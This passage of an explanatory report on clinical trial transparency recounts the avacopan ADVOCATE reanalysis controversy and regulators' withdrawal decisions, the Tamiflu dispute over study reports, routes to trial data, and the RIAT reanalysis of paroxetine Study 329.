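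The application had been controversial even without this information. The FDA's primary review team did not recommend approval, and its outside advisers voted only 10 to 8 that the balance of benefits and risks supported it. The division director recommended approval anyway, citing the superior result at week 52, the rarity of the disease and the lack of good alternatives. The FDA now says he would have decided differently had he known the facts.

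Peer reviewers at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the trial in 2021, probably had even less chance of noticing, because a manuscript based on the second database would show no sign of the first. Jayne was the article's first author, and ChemoCentryx's chief executive was a co-author.

The first result came out through a lawsuit. Investors sued ChemoCentryx for securities fraud in May 2021, and their lawyers gave company documents and testimony to an expert witness, Marc Walton. His report, filed in court on 29 May 2025, described the failed analysis and the nine changes. The lawyers sent it to the FDA, which demanded an explanation from Amgen in July. Amgen confirmed the key facts in August, a week after the judge ruled for ChemoCentryx without addressing the allegations. The most important evidence about the trial emerged more than three years after approval.

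Amgen objects that the investors paid Walton and that he did not see the master file or the second day of Bekker's testimony. Those gaps could affect how one judges Bekker's motives, but they do not change the dates, the emails or the two p-values, which come from the company's own records.

### Can a new judgement rescue the trial?

The FDA asked Amgen in January 2026 to withdraw the drug voluntarily. Amgen refused and hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute to judge every patient again. Duke's specialists did not know which treatment each patient had received or how each had been judged before. Amgen sent the FDA the charter and analysis plan for this review in March. The table compares the results for sustained remission at week 52. Amgen's p-values are one-sided, so they are doubled here to match the FDA's two-sided ones.

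| Judgement | Avacopan | Prednisone | Adjusted difference (95% interval) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lock, 5 November 2019 | 104/166 (62.7%) | 90/164 (54.9%) | 8.4 points (−1.7 to 18.5) | 0.1025 |
| Second lock, 20 November 2019 | 109/166 (65.7%) | 90/164 (54.9%) | 12.5 points (2.6 to 22.3) | 0.0132 |
| Duke, 2026 | 102/166 (61.4%) | 86/164 (52.4%) | 9.8 points (−0.3 to 19.9) | 0.056 |

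Duke agreed with four of the five decisive changes, which supports Amgen's claim that most of them corrected real errors. But when Duke's specialists judged every patient, rather than just nine selected ones, avacopan was no longer significantly better. Amgen says the result missed the threshold by one patient. Duke also disagreed with earlier judgements at week 52 for about 7% of patients, roughly 24 people. If competent specialists can disagree about 24 patients, a result that depends on one patient is too fragile to support a claim of superiority.

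Robert Gibbons, a statistician at the University of Chicago who gave evidence for Amgen, argues that a p-value just above the threshold means much the same as one just below it. He is right, and all three estimates suggest that avacopan may have a moderate advantage. The FDA has approved other drugs whose trials narrowly missed the threshold, including the blood thinner betrixaban, whose trial had a p-value of 0.054. These are reasons to approve a drug despite uncertainty, but they do not make the second result from 2019 reliable.

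Amgen also reports that avacopan remains significantly better when the five reclassified patients are left out. This is weak evidence, because the committee had originally counted all five as failures on avacopan, and removing them automatically raises that group's success rate.

The FDA argues that no further analysis can save the trial, because each new attempt adds to the risk of a false positive and different adjudicators may reach different answers from the same records. Gibbons replies that the false positive risk arises when researchers test several endpoints or use several methods, and that ADVOCATE's endpoints and methods never changed. That definition is too narrow to cover the 2019 changes, when staff tested the same endpoint again because the first test had failed. Retesting for that reason gives an ineffective drug another chance to succeed.

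The FDA's objection is less convincing for Duke's review, which covered every patient, used blinded judges and followed a plan written in advance. Amgen knew the earlier results when it commissioned the review, but Duke did not find superiority, so there is no positive finding on that question to distrust. The FDA has also accepted repeated judgements before. In a trial of the osteoporosis drug abaloparatide, staff found discrepancies in the fracture records after the company had judged the fractures and locked the database. Blinded reviewers then judged all the fractures again, and the FDA's medical reviewers knew this when they recommended the drug.

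The agency's stronger argument is that a company would risk little by deceiving the regulator if it could hide a failed result, get its drug approved and then reanalyse the data once someone found out. This is a good reason not to base approval on a later analysis, even a well-conducted one, but that analysis may still contain information about whether the drug works.

Non-inferiority did not depend on the nine patients. The protocol allowed avacopan to do up to 20 points worse than prednisone, and even in the first analysis the confidence interval ruled out anything more than 1.7 points worse at week 52. According to Amgen, patients on avacopan also had a median steroid exposure more than 80% lower. That would be a benefit if avacopan was what kept them well. But many patients in both groups took additional steroids, so the FDA described ADVOCATE in 2021 as a comparison of avacopan plus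 lower-dose steroids with higher-dose steroids. No group received lower-dose steroids without avacopan, so non-inferiority alone cannot show how much the drug contributed.

Putman still thinks avacopan works. He points to better kidney function and better patient-reported health, which the nine changes did not affect. He also notes that patients who started on rituximab received no maintenance treatment later in the trial, and that those on prednisone did much worse than those on avacopan. This suggests that avacopan had some effect, but also that the trial compared it with inadequate treatment. The FDA's division director found in 2021 that the secondary results were not consistently favourable, although relapse rates favoured avacopan.

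Uncertainty about the benefit matters more because the drug can harm the liver. The FDA has identified 76 cases of liver injury possibly or probably linked to avacopan, including eight deaths. Most of the cases came from Japan, and the reports do not show how often such injuries occur.

A reanalysis can correct biased judgements about patients, but it can't provide the evidence that a larger trial would. ADVOCATE's designers chose its size to detect a difference of 18 points, so it was too small to detect one of 10 points reliably. When the FDA approved the drug, it required another randomised trial. That trial had enrolled only 21 of the planned 300 patients by the company's last annual report before the notice.

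### What journals and regulators decided

The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the ADVOCATE article on 29 June 2026, according to Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*. The European Union revoked the drug's authorisation in early August, and its regulators cited "serious breaches" of the trial's protocol, as Kansteiner (2026) reported in *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*.

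The UK medicines regulator, MHRA (2026), concluded that the trial could no longer show that the drug works. It barred new patients from starting treatment on or after 1 September 2026 and intends to revoke the authorisation on 1 March 2027. Health Canada asked for more evidence, found it insufficient and decided to remove the drug from the market. Existing patients in Canada can keep receiving it until 22 May 2027.

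The US process is slower because the company has a right to request a hearing. Amgen submitted its evidence on 23 July 2026 and asked the FDA to drop the proposal, rule in its favour or hold a hearing before an advisory committee. Wexler reported in *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy* that US regulators were still considering the case on 31 August. The drug stays on sale until the company withdraws it or the FDA Commissioner orders its removal, according to the FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*. About 3,500 Americans were taking it in February 2026.

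## How outsiders obtain trial data

The failed first analysis of ADVOCATE came to light because investors sued and their lawyers obtained the company's files. Researchers who doubt a published result cannot get files this way. They depend on what sponsors post, what regulators release and what companies agree to share. Until about 2010, they often had little more than the journal article. A long dispute over an influenza drug helped change this.

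### The request for the Tamiflu reports

Governments stockpiled oseltamivir, which the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu, to prepare for an influenza pandemic. Before the 2009 pandemic, the US stock alone was worth nearly $1.5 billion. Officials there and elsewhere expected the drug to prevent complications such as pneumonia and to keep people out of hospital. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most claims of these benefits to a single 2003 paper that pooled ten of Roche's own trials. The FDA knew of the same trials and had concluded that they did not show that the drug reduced complications. It required Roche to state this on the label and cited the company for claiming otherwise.

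In September 2009 Tom Jefferson asked Roche for the data behind the 2003 paper. He needed them within weeks to update a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. According to *Tamiflu* (Payne 2012), Roche first asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement, then refused to share the data because another group was starting a similar analysis. The agreement would have required the reviewers to keep both the data and the agreement's existence secret. They declined, because signing would have prevented them from showing readers where their results came from.

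That December, after the reviewers publicly questioned the drug's benefits, Roche promised to release "full study reports" on the ten trials within days. It released about 3,200 pages, or roughly 320 per trial. A full report on a large trial typically runs to 2,000 or 3,000 pages, according to a Roche manager quoted in *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials* (Cohen, 2013). The missing material included the protocols and the history of amendments. The reviewers did not realise at first how much was missing, and Roche later pointed out that they had seemed satisfied.

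Roche gave changing reasons for withholding the rest, which Doshi and colleagues list with dates. The company cited patient confidentiality and intellectual property, questioned the reviewers' independence, and complained that the reviewers had copied journalists into the correspondence. It also asked for their analysis plan, which they thought was a reasonable request, and they supplied it in December 2010. In April 2011 Roche told the reviewers that they had all the detail they needed and that weighing benefits against risks was a job for regulators. But the European regulator, EMA, did not have the full reports on at least 15 of the Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

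The reviewers got further with a freedom-of-information request to EMA, which sent them tens of thousands of pages in 2011. The *BMJ*, the medical journal that had published their 2009 review, put the correspondence with Roche online in October 2012. On 2 April 2013, three and a half years after the first request, Roche offered edited reports on all 74 trials it had sponsored.

### What the full reports changed

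*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) used 107 clinical study reports on oseltamivir and a similar drug, zanamivir. Its formal analysis of oseltamivir covered 20 trials with 9,623 participants. In adults, the drug cut the time until symptoms first eased from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions. Fewer patients on the drug reported pneumonia, but these reports were unverified. The difference was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, and no treatment trial reported on pneumonia confirmed by X-ray.

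A year later, Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015) analysed individual patient data from nine Roche trials with 4,328 adults and reached a more favourable view in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*. Roche supplied the data and paid for the work through a foundation. Neither Roche nor the foundation had a role in the analysis or the decision to publish, according to the acknowledgment reproduced by CEBM, an Oxford research centre. The table compares the two teams' results for the treatment of adults.

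| Outcome | Jefferson and colleagues, 2014 | Dobson and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, all patients | 16.8 hours shorter | 17.8 hours shorter |
| Symptoms, confirmed influenza | No estimate | 25.2 hours shorter |
| Hospital admissions | No significant difference (all patients) | 0.6% on the drug, 1.7% on placebo (confirmed influenza) |
| Chest complications | Unverified pneumonia 1 point lower (all patients) | Complications needing antibiotics: 4.9% against 8.7% (confirmed influenza) |
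| Nausea | 3.7 points higher | 3.7 points higher |
| Vomiting | 4.6 points higher | 4.7 points higher |
| Psychiatric effects | More at the higher dose in two trials | No effect found |

The two teams mostly agreed where they measured the same outcome in the same kind of patient. Much of their disagreement comes from which patients they counted. Some people who enter an influenza trial with a fever and a cough turn out to have another infection, and an influenza drug is unlikely to help them. Dobson and colleagues therefore based their claims about complications and hospital admissions on patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* notes that their analysis found no benefit in the other patients.

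Asking how the drug affects only infected patients is medically sensible, but it weakens the protection that randomisation gives. Influenza can be confirmed by a fourfold rise in antibodies after the illness, and Jefferson and colleagues found that patients on oseltamivir were about 8% less likely to show such a rise. If the drug affects who counts as infected, infected patients on the drug may differ from those on placebo in ways that have nothing to do with its benefits. Doctors who prescribe without a test also need to know the effect in everyone they treat. The difference in admissions is based on a few dozen events at most, so reclassifying a handful of patients could change it noticeably.

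Neither analysis could show whether the drug saves lives in a pandemic, a main reason for stockpiling it. A later review, *Antivirals for treatment of severe influenza*, still rated the effect on deaths among severely ill patients as very uncertain. The full reports did correct the public record on several other points. They revealed serious adverse events in trials whose published articles mentioned none, and let the reviewers count how many trials existed.

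### Registries and results laws

A trial registry is a public website where the sponsor describes a trial before it starts and later posts a summary of the results. Anyone can read it without signing anything. Entries contain group totals but no patient records. German assessors compared registry entries, journal articles and clinical study reports on 12 items of method and outcome. The study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, registry entries on 51% and articles on 46%, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*. A registry is most useful for showing that a trial took place, because outsiders can then ask for the missing results.

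US and EU laws generally give sponsors a year to post a summary of a trial's results, counted in the US from the last measurement of the primary endpoint and in the EU from the end of the trial. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that an academic study found half of all trials of medicines in Europe were violating the EU law, which took effect in January 2022. In June 2026, twenty health groups urged the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to act. The agency announced measures in July and had begun to carry them out by November.

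Canada has so far relied on voluntary disclosure. On 29 July 2026, Health Canada opened a search portal for trials and issued guidance that asks sponsors to register their trials and disclose the results. The guidance is not legally binding because the department wanted to give sponsors time to adapt, according to Fasken's *Health Canada Launches Clinical Trial Search Portal* (2026).

### Study reports from regulators

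In October 2016 EMA began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications, under Policy 0070, which covers applications from 2015 onwards. EMA's *Clinical data publication* lists the documents included: the company's overview and summaries, the clinical study reports, the protocols, the statistical methods and a blank case report form. EMA does not publish the completed forms or the appendices that list individual patients. Readers must open an account and accept terms of use to view the documents on screen or download them.

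The company proposes what to redact from its reports, EMA reviews the proposal and the company submits a revised version. Blue boxes cover personal details and black boxes cover commercial secrets. The company has to justify the black boxes, and EMA generally does not consider clinical data commercially confidential. Its *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025) asks companies to assess the actual risk that someone could identify a patient, and to alter details where possible instead of deleting them, so that the reports stay useful. But it treats all handwriting as personal data, so doctors' handwritten comments are redacted.

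EMA aims to publish clinical data within 120 days of its expert committee's opinion, according to *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024). It missed this target by a wide margin for years because it suspended publication in December 2018, while it moved from London to Amsterdam. It resumed publishing in 2020 for COVID-19 medicines and in September 2023 for other medicines with new active substances. In 2025 it extended the policy to nearly all new applications, including those that fail or that companies withdraw, and to major new uses of existing drugs. The policy still excludes generics and biosimilars, which are copies of existing medicines. EMA published 5,370 documents from 92 applications and similar procedures in 2025, roughly the same as in 2024, according to its *Key figures in 2025*. It proposed to publish older files only on request.

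Canada has had a firmer legal basis for releasing trial data since 2019. Under its regulations, clinical information in an application stops being confidential once Health Canada has made its final decision. The department publishes some files on its own initiative and others on request, though it may first have to digitise paper records. In December 2025, as part of a campaign against red tape, it ended automatic release for Class III medical devices, the second-highest risk class, which includes many implants (Health Canada, *Change in disclosure approach for Class III medical devices Clinical information*, 2025). Anyone can still request those files, and the change does not affect the highest-risk devices.

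Published study reports are much better than journal articles, but the sponsor still writes them. The avacopan report included only the second database lock date, so publishing it would still have left out the first.

### Requests and lawsuits

Outsiders can use freedom-of-information requests to obtain unpublished documents that a regulator holds. Officials decide what to release and what to black out, and the requester normally does not have to sign an agreement. Doshi and colleagues warn that requests to the FDA can take months or years, and that researchers have to guess what to ask for because regulators publish no inventory of their files. The FDA long maintained that the US freedom-of-information law did not cover companies' safety and effectiveness data.

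Lawsuits can uncover emails, drafts and memos that regulators never receive. They are the best source on who knew what and when, as the rofecoxib and avacopan cases show. But they help only where someone has a legal claim and the money to pursue it. A judge decides what the parties must exchange and often lets them keep it secret. The process can take years, as it did with avacopan.

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) settled a 2004 lawsuit by agreeing to post details of all its trials online. Outside researchers used unpublished results from these trials to show that GSK's diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) might cause heart attacks, and the EMA suspended the drug in 2010. Legal pressure also helped make the documents from GSK's Study 329 public.

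### Data-sharing platforms and journals

These routes don't normally provide individual patient data in a form a computer can analyse. For that, researchers mostly use platforms that handle requests on behalf of many sponsors. In 2012 GSK announced that it would share trial data with researchers who had a reasonable scientific question, a protocol and a commitment to publish, as CIDRAP's *BMJ renews pressure on Roche to release all Tamiflu trial data* reported. Its website grew into ClinicalStudyDataRequest, which other companies joined. Other platforms include the YODA Project, run by Yale University, and Vivli, a non-profit platform based in the US.

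The procedure is similar on YODA, ClinicalStudyDataRequest and Vivli. A researcher submits a proposal with an analysis plan and declares any conflicts of interest. Reviewers then judge whether the question is scientific and the team competent. The Yale team decides at YODA, an independent panel decides at ClinicalStudyDataRequest, and each data owner on Vivli chooses its own review arrangement. The researcher's university signs an agreement not to identify patients, pass on the data or use them for anything else. The sponsor removes names, exact dates and other identifying details. The researcher now usually works on a secure remote computer and can take out only the results. The whole process commonly takes months.

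Reviewers turn down few complete proposals, but approval rates make trial data seem easier to obtain than it is, because they exclude trials that sponsors never listed and researchers who gave up. The secure rooms where researchers analyze the data also make it awkward to combine trials from different platforms, and a reanalyst may be unable to check the order of events if dates are missing.

Medical journals that follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors require a trial's authors to state whether they will share their data, but accept "no" as an answer. Naudet and colleagues, in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing*, call this policy inadequate because a plan to share does not ensure that anyone shares, and they want journals to enforce a stronger one. Even when a team that included Naudet requested the data behind 37 trials in two journals that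 make sharing a condition of publication, it obtained them for only 17.

### What sponsors fear

Patient privacy is the sponsors' most serious objection. Removing a name may not protect someone with a rare disease if the file still gives an age, a country and the date of a hospital stay. Secure rooms and contracts reduce this risk for individual records. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold a protocol or an analysis plan, because neither contains patient data.

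Companies also worry that a rival could use their trials to win approval for its own product. EMA's terms of use forbid this, but a company would have to detect the breach and go to court to enforce them. Doshi and colleagues found no commercially sensitive information in the lightly redacted reports that EMA sent them. Those reports covered one drug that had been on sale for a decade, so the finding may not hold for a new medicine whose manufacturing or testing methods still give its maker an advantage.

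A competitor or a lawyer's paid expert has a motive to search a dataset for something alarming. Platforms require researchers to submit an analysis plan, so readers can check whether the published analysis is the one the researcher proposed. People who use published study reports don't have to submit a plan. Contracts that exclude litigation can also prevent useful findings, since a paid expert in a lawsuit exposed the avacopan changes.

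The work of checking documents, which run to thousands of pages for each large trial, gets less attention in the debate but has done more to limit access. EMA's suspension lasted almost five years for most medicines, and Health Canada scaled back disclosure for devices to save administrative work. Neither agency based its decision on a finding that disclosure had harmed a patient or a company.

### What "full access to the data" means

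Many journals ask authors to sign a statement that they had full access to all the data and take responsibility for the analysis. The statement can guarantee little, though readers may take it as a sign that someone independent has looked at the records. A dispute over TriNetX, a company that sells access to hospitals' electronic health records, illustrates the problem.

Most researchers who publish with TriNetX use its dashboard. They choose a group of patients and a comparison, and the company's software returns counts, averages and estimates of risk. They never see individual patients' records. In Retraction Watch's *The uncomfortable truth an explosion of papers reveals* (2026), Rhodes, Schumacher and Shoag argue that these researchers cannot honestly sign the usual statement. The company's private code matches different hospitals' coding systems and handles contradictory entries, and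 neither authors nor readers can check how. The underlying records also change constantly, so researchers may be unable to reproduce their own results. A search on 19 August 2026 found more than 4,400 articles that mention TriNetX.

Rhodes had co-authored papers of this kind before he thought the problem through. He and his two co-authors concede that TriNetX, unlike a drug company analysing its own trial, probably has no stake in the result of any one study. Researchers can also ask for individual records, though few seem to. The three mainly propose that papers state plainly that the researchers did not have access to the data and that the code belongs to the company. They want journals to correct articles that claim otherwise, and to retract those whose authors misrepresented their access.

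Rasmussen and colleagues found that statements about data access in company trials can be vague. An academic could truthfully claim full access after receiving summary tables, a cleaned dataset or the original case report forms. A useful statement would list the files received, who ran the analysis and the date of the database version, since a database can change after unblinding, as the avacopan trial's did.

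## How a reanalysis is done: Study 329

Researchers who obtain a trial's files can analyse them in many ways, and readers need some assurance that they didn't just pick the analysis that suited them. In June 2013, Doshi, Dickersin and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in *Restoring invisible and abandoned trials* (RIAT). Study 329, which tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in teenagers, was the first misreported trial that an outside team reanalysed using the procedure. The trial's investigators had concluded in 2001 that the drug was "generally well tolerated and effective", but the reanalysts concluded in 2015 that it was "ineffective and unsafe".

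### The RIAT procedure

Doshi's group held about 178,000 pages of company documents released through lawsuits and requests to the European regulator. Some described trials that had never appeared in a journal, and others contradicted the published articles. The group called a trial abandoned if its sponsor had stopped working to publish it, or if someone had documented misreporting and the authors had not corrected it. They argued that outsiders should then be free to publish the trial.

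The reanalysts start by gathering the clinical study report, any other data they can get, and evidence that the trial is abandoned. For a published trial, this might be letters to the journal pointing out the misreporting. They then announce publicly what they hold and write to the sponsor and the original authors, who have a year to publish or correct the trial. They keep dated copies of these notices to show a journal why they intervened, and ask its editors whether they would consider an article.

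The reanalysts report the analyses that the original protocol specified, including formal amendments, and label any others as unplanned. This limits their freedom to choose a method, because someone who devises a better one years later may already know what it will show. They also fill in an audit record, a checklist that gives the page and paragraph of the study report behind each part of the new article. A study report can be more than a thousand times as long as the article, and the record lets readers check what the writers used. The underlying data go online with the article.

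The proposal left several questions open, such as whether the original investigators should have a right to join the reanalysis. Its steps don't require the reanalysts to be neutral, which became a problem for Study 329.

### Two failed endpoints

SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GSK in 2000, began the trial in 1994 at psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada. The 275 patients were 12 to 18 years old and had been depressed for more than a year on average. Researchers randomly assigned 93 to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine, an older antidepressant, and 87 to placebo for eight weeks. The imipramine dose averaged 206 mg a day, which was high for adolescents; the average was 140 mg in six earlier adult trials that the company had submitted to the FDA. By the company's count, 30 of the 95 imipramine patients left the trial because of adverse events, which made paroxetine look gentler.

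The protocol named two primary endpoints, both based on the Hamilton scale, which rates depression from 0 to 52. One was the average fall in score. The other was the proportion of patients who responded, meaning their score fell by at least half or to 8 or lower. Patients started at about 19, and the protocol defined a 4-point advantage over placebo as large enough to matter.

On 14 June 2013, the RIAT researchers asked GSK whether it would correct the published account. The company did not offer to, and later wrote that it did "not agree that the article is false, fraudulent or misleading". A team of seven took on the reanalysis and sent GSK an analysis plan in October. GSK approved the plan in December. It had already put the study report on its website. The settlement that committed GSK to posting its trial data was with New York State and cost $2.5 million, according to David Healy, a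 psychiatrist and one of the seven, in *The Troubled Life of Study 329* (2015).

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reported the reanalysis in the *BMJ*. The table shows the results at week eight. For patients who dropped out, it uses their last recorded score, as the protocol required.

| Primary endpoint | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | p-value, 2001 (paroxetine against placebo) | p-value, 2015 (all three groups) |
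|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in Hamilton score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Patients who responded | 60/90 (66.7%) | 55/94 (58.5%) | 48/87 (55.2%) | 0.11 | 0.27 |

The reanalysts' efficacy figures matched those in the company's study report. Their p-values differ from the 2001 paper's because its authors compared paroxetine directly with placebo. The protocol called for first testing whether the three groups differed at all, and allowed comparisons between pairs only if that test was significant, which reduces the chance of a false positive. The reanalysts followed this rule but also printed the pairwise results in an appendix, because statisticians disagree about whether the rule is necessary. Paroxetine showed no significant benefit over placebo on either endpoint, with or without the rule.

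Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 1.6 points on the Hamilton scale. That is a small effect size, about 0.2 by a rough calculation from the published standard errors. The response rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than on placebo, but the 95% interval runs from about 3 points lower to 26 points higher. That interval includes a useful benefit, so "ineffective" is too strong a word for a trial that only failed to show that paroxetine works in teenagers.

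The choice of method does matter for patients who completed all eight weeks. Of these, 81% responded on paroxetine and 65% on placebo. Comparing only these two groups gives a p-value of about 0.045, while testing all three groups together gives 0.13. However, the protocol made the analysis that includes dropouts the definitive one, and that analysis is safer because patients who leave a trial often differ from those who stay.

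### The outcomes that made the drug look effective

The 2001 article reported eight outcomes. Four were significant, and none of those four appeared in the protocol or its amendments. The company's study report covered 28 outcomes, each with two drug comparisons and two ways of handling dropouts, for a total of up to 112 overlapping tests. The 2001 analysis did not correct for multiple testing.

Ten of the 22 original authors defended the extra outcomes in a letter to the *BMJ*, *Response from the authors of the original Study 329* (Keller, Birmaher and colleagues, 2016). They said that the academics, not the company, had added the outcomes before unblinding, because psychiatrists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale worked well in young patients. They also pointed out that the article had reported both failed endpoints with their p-values.

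Jureidini, Healy and colleagues replied in *Study 329* (2016) that two of the four new outcomes came from the Hamilton scale, while none of the planned secondary outcomes that the original authors dropped did. Doubts about the scale are therefore a poor explanation for the changes. The company's study report mentions an analysis plan from about two months before unblinding, but neither GSK nor the original authors had produced it despite repeated requests. The reanalysts added that the new outcomes were significant in the final week but in none of the seven before it.

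Even if the authors chose the outcomes honestly and in time, four successes among so many tests are weak evidence when both main tests have failed. Yet the article concluded without qualification that paroxetine was effective. According to documents described in Gizmodo's *Judge Kills Lawsuit Against Infamous Study That Might Have Increased Teen Suicides* (2026), a communications agency working for the company wrote the first draft. The authors deny that the article was ghostwritten.

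### Recounting the harms

Le Noury and colleagues found problems with how company staff copied the doctors' words into the study report's listings, how coders translated those words into standard terms, and which counts the original authors reported.

The company's own coding dictionary listed suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability" and aggression under "hostility". The reanalysts recoded the doctors' words with MedDRA, the international dictionary that the FDA and GSK now use, which includes terms such as "suicidal ideation". A research assistant who took no part in the coding copied the entries, without the drug names, into spreadsheets. Either Joanna Le Noury or Healy assigned the new terms, and the other checked them. The team added the drug names only after the coding was finished.

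The listings omitted some events that appeared in the report's descriptions of individual patients, so the team asked GSK for the case report forms. After negotiation, the company provided about 77,000 pages, roughly 280 per patient, through a remote viewer that the team nicknamed "the periscope". It showed one page at a time and did not allow printing, so the reanalysts could not prepare packets for several independent coders or write notes in the margins. Reading a third of the forms took about a thousand hours.

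The reanalysis team read the forms of 93 patients: 85 whom the study report listed as leaving the trial early, and eight others who they knew had become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing. Le Noury reviewed all 93 forms, and John Nardo, a retired psychiatrist, was the second reviewer. The two agreed on the coding but did not measure how often their first judgements matched.

The listings left out 23 events that the forms recorded for patients on paroxetine, 17 for those on imipramine and ten for those on placebo. These were 14% of the paroxetine events on the forms and 13% of the placebo events, so the copying does not seem to have favoured the drug overall. About half of the missing paroxetine events were psychiatric. The team chose these patients because they had left the trial or become suicidal, so the percentages may not hold for the other patients.

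The reanalysts went through the records case by case for suicidal and self-harming behaviour, and classed some events as definite and others as possible. They also reconsidered why patients had left the trial. For the first eight weeks, the company had listed one overdose on paroxetine among the reasons for leaving but had put no one under suicidality. The reanalysts put five patients on paroxetine, two on imipramine and one on placebo in that category. One of the five had attempted suicide three days after stopping the drug, and the company had counted this patient as a dropout from the later, six-month phase.

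| Count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adverse events, 2001 article | 265 | 340 | 207 |
| All adverse events, company's study report | 338 | 493 | 277 |
| All adverse events, reanalysis | 481 | 552 | 330 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-harming events, 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-harming events, company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
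| Patients with suicidal or self-harming events, reanalysis | 11 | 4 (1 only possible) | 2 (1 only possible) |

The totals for all events are less informative than they look, because the 2001 article listed only events that affected at least 5% of patients, which was bound to make its totals lower. The reanalysis counted more events in every group, and the rate per patient on paroxetine rose from 1.2 times the placebo rate in the article to 1.4 times in the reanalysis. The reanalysts also seem to have misreported the company's totals. The categories they list from the company's study report add up to 459 events on paroxetine and 307 on placebo, not the stated 338 and 277. If the categories are right, the company's total for paroxetine was already close to the reanalysts' own.

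The article's grouping of events hid more than its totals did. It combined psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", which gave 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Headaches and dizziness are also common on placebo, where they made up 50 of the 65 events. Without them, 61 events remain on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, a fourfold difference even without recoding any events. The reanalysts counted 103 psychiatric events on paroxetine and 24 on placebo. Doctors had rated 32 of the psychiatric events on paroxetine as severe, compared with six on placebo.

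The article also reported serious adverse events in 11 paroxetine patients and two placebo patients, but added that doctors had linked only one of the 11 to the drug. These judgements were unreliable because some doctors already knew which treatment the patient had received. One doctor who knew that a patient was on placebo judged a suicidal event "definitely related to treatment", reasoning that the placebo had failed to help.

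### What the critics said

Keller and colleagues complained that the people who recoded the harms were not blind to treatment. Jureidini and colleagues answered that both coders were blind, as their article had stated. The spreadsheet method supports their answer, but blinding may have been imperfect in such a well-known trial. Healy could have recognised some patients, because he had worked on paroxetine lawsuits and the study report, which describes the most serious cases, had been public for years. Heart problems would also have suggested that a patient was taking imipramine.

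The doctors who saw the patients had written of suicidal thoughts and acts, and the company's coders had labelled these emotional lability. The reanalysis team went back to the doctors' words, which removed a layer of interpretation. The critics' other complaint about coding, that the team had arbitrarily relabelled emotional lability as suicidality, therefore gets the order of events wrong.

Keller's group also objected that the reanalysts had judged a trial from the 1990s by later standards. The objection is fair for MedDRA, which they said was not available when they did the study, but it does not apply to the main result, because the reanalysts used the company's own protocol. *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) reported that an FDA officer who reviewed the trial in 2002 had already called it "a failed trial".

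The reanalysts' prior involvement in the dispute is a more serious concern. Healy had been an expert witness against GSK in paroxetine cases. A law firm had paid Jon Jureidini, a child psychiatrist, to analyse documents for a class action over Study 329, and he had campaigned for years to have the article retracted. Both disclosed this work in the *BMJ*. Jureidini told a reporter, "We can't protect ourselves completely from our own biases", which Keller's group quoted against him. His team replied that the best protection was to follow the protocol and release the data. That is a good answer on efficacy, where their figures matched the company's, but a weaker one on harms, because the protocol named no coding dictionary and outsiders cannot freely consult the case report forms. A second recoding by people with no stake in the dispute would be more convincing.

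Keller's group also argued that no single method of reanalysis is correct and that small choices can change the result. They were partly right, as the count of suicidal patients shows. The reanalysts included the weeks in which patients gradually came off their drugs, while the company assigned some of the suicidal events from those weeks to the later phase. Including this period is reasonable because withdrawal can cause harm, but the two counts therefore cover different spans of time. The reanalysts also acknowledged that three of their cases could be classed differently.

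The reanalysts ran no significance tests on harms because they knew of no valid way to interpret them, and Keller's group strongly disagreed. A simple test of paroxetine against placebo gives a p-value of about 0.21 using the article's count of suicidal patients, 0.07 using the study report's and 0.02 using the reanalysts'. If two of the reanalysts' 11 paroxetine cases should not have been counted, the last figure would be about 0.06. One small trial therefore cannot settle how much paroxetine raises the risk.

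Keller's group cited an FDA analysis that pooled trials in young people taking SSRIs, the class of antidepressants that includes paroxetine. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour were about twice as common on the drugs as on placebo, with a confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.98 times. The group stressed that the increase in Study 329 was not statistically significant by itself, but the study's interval in that analysis ran from 0.42 to 33.21, which is too wide to be reassuring. The pooled result suggests that the increase in Study 329 was at least partly real. The pooled result covers suicidal thoughts and attempts, not deaths. Pies (2026), writing with George Dawson in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, concludes that completed suicides have not increased in younger patients.

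Whichever side is right about the coding, paroxetine failed both of its main tests, and the 2001 article reported fewer suicidal patients on the drug than the company's own study report did. The exact figure of 11 depends on judgement. Later evidence has not supported the claim that paroxetine works at this age. In *Necessary but still unacknowledged lessons from pediatric fluoxetine trials*, the researcher Martin Plöderl notes that two large reviews, from 2016 and 2020, found only fluoxetine (Prozac) significantly better than placebo in young people.

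The study report was enough to recheck the efficacy results, but it omitted adverse events that appeared on the case report forms. Jureidini and Raven (2015), two of the reanalysts, argued that checking harms requires both the forms and individual patient data. They expected later reanalyses to be reasonably cheap if companies supplied the records in a usable format.

### Calls for retraction

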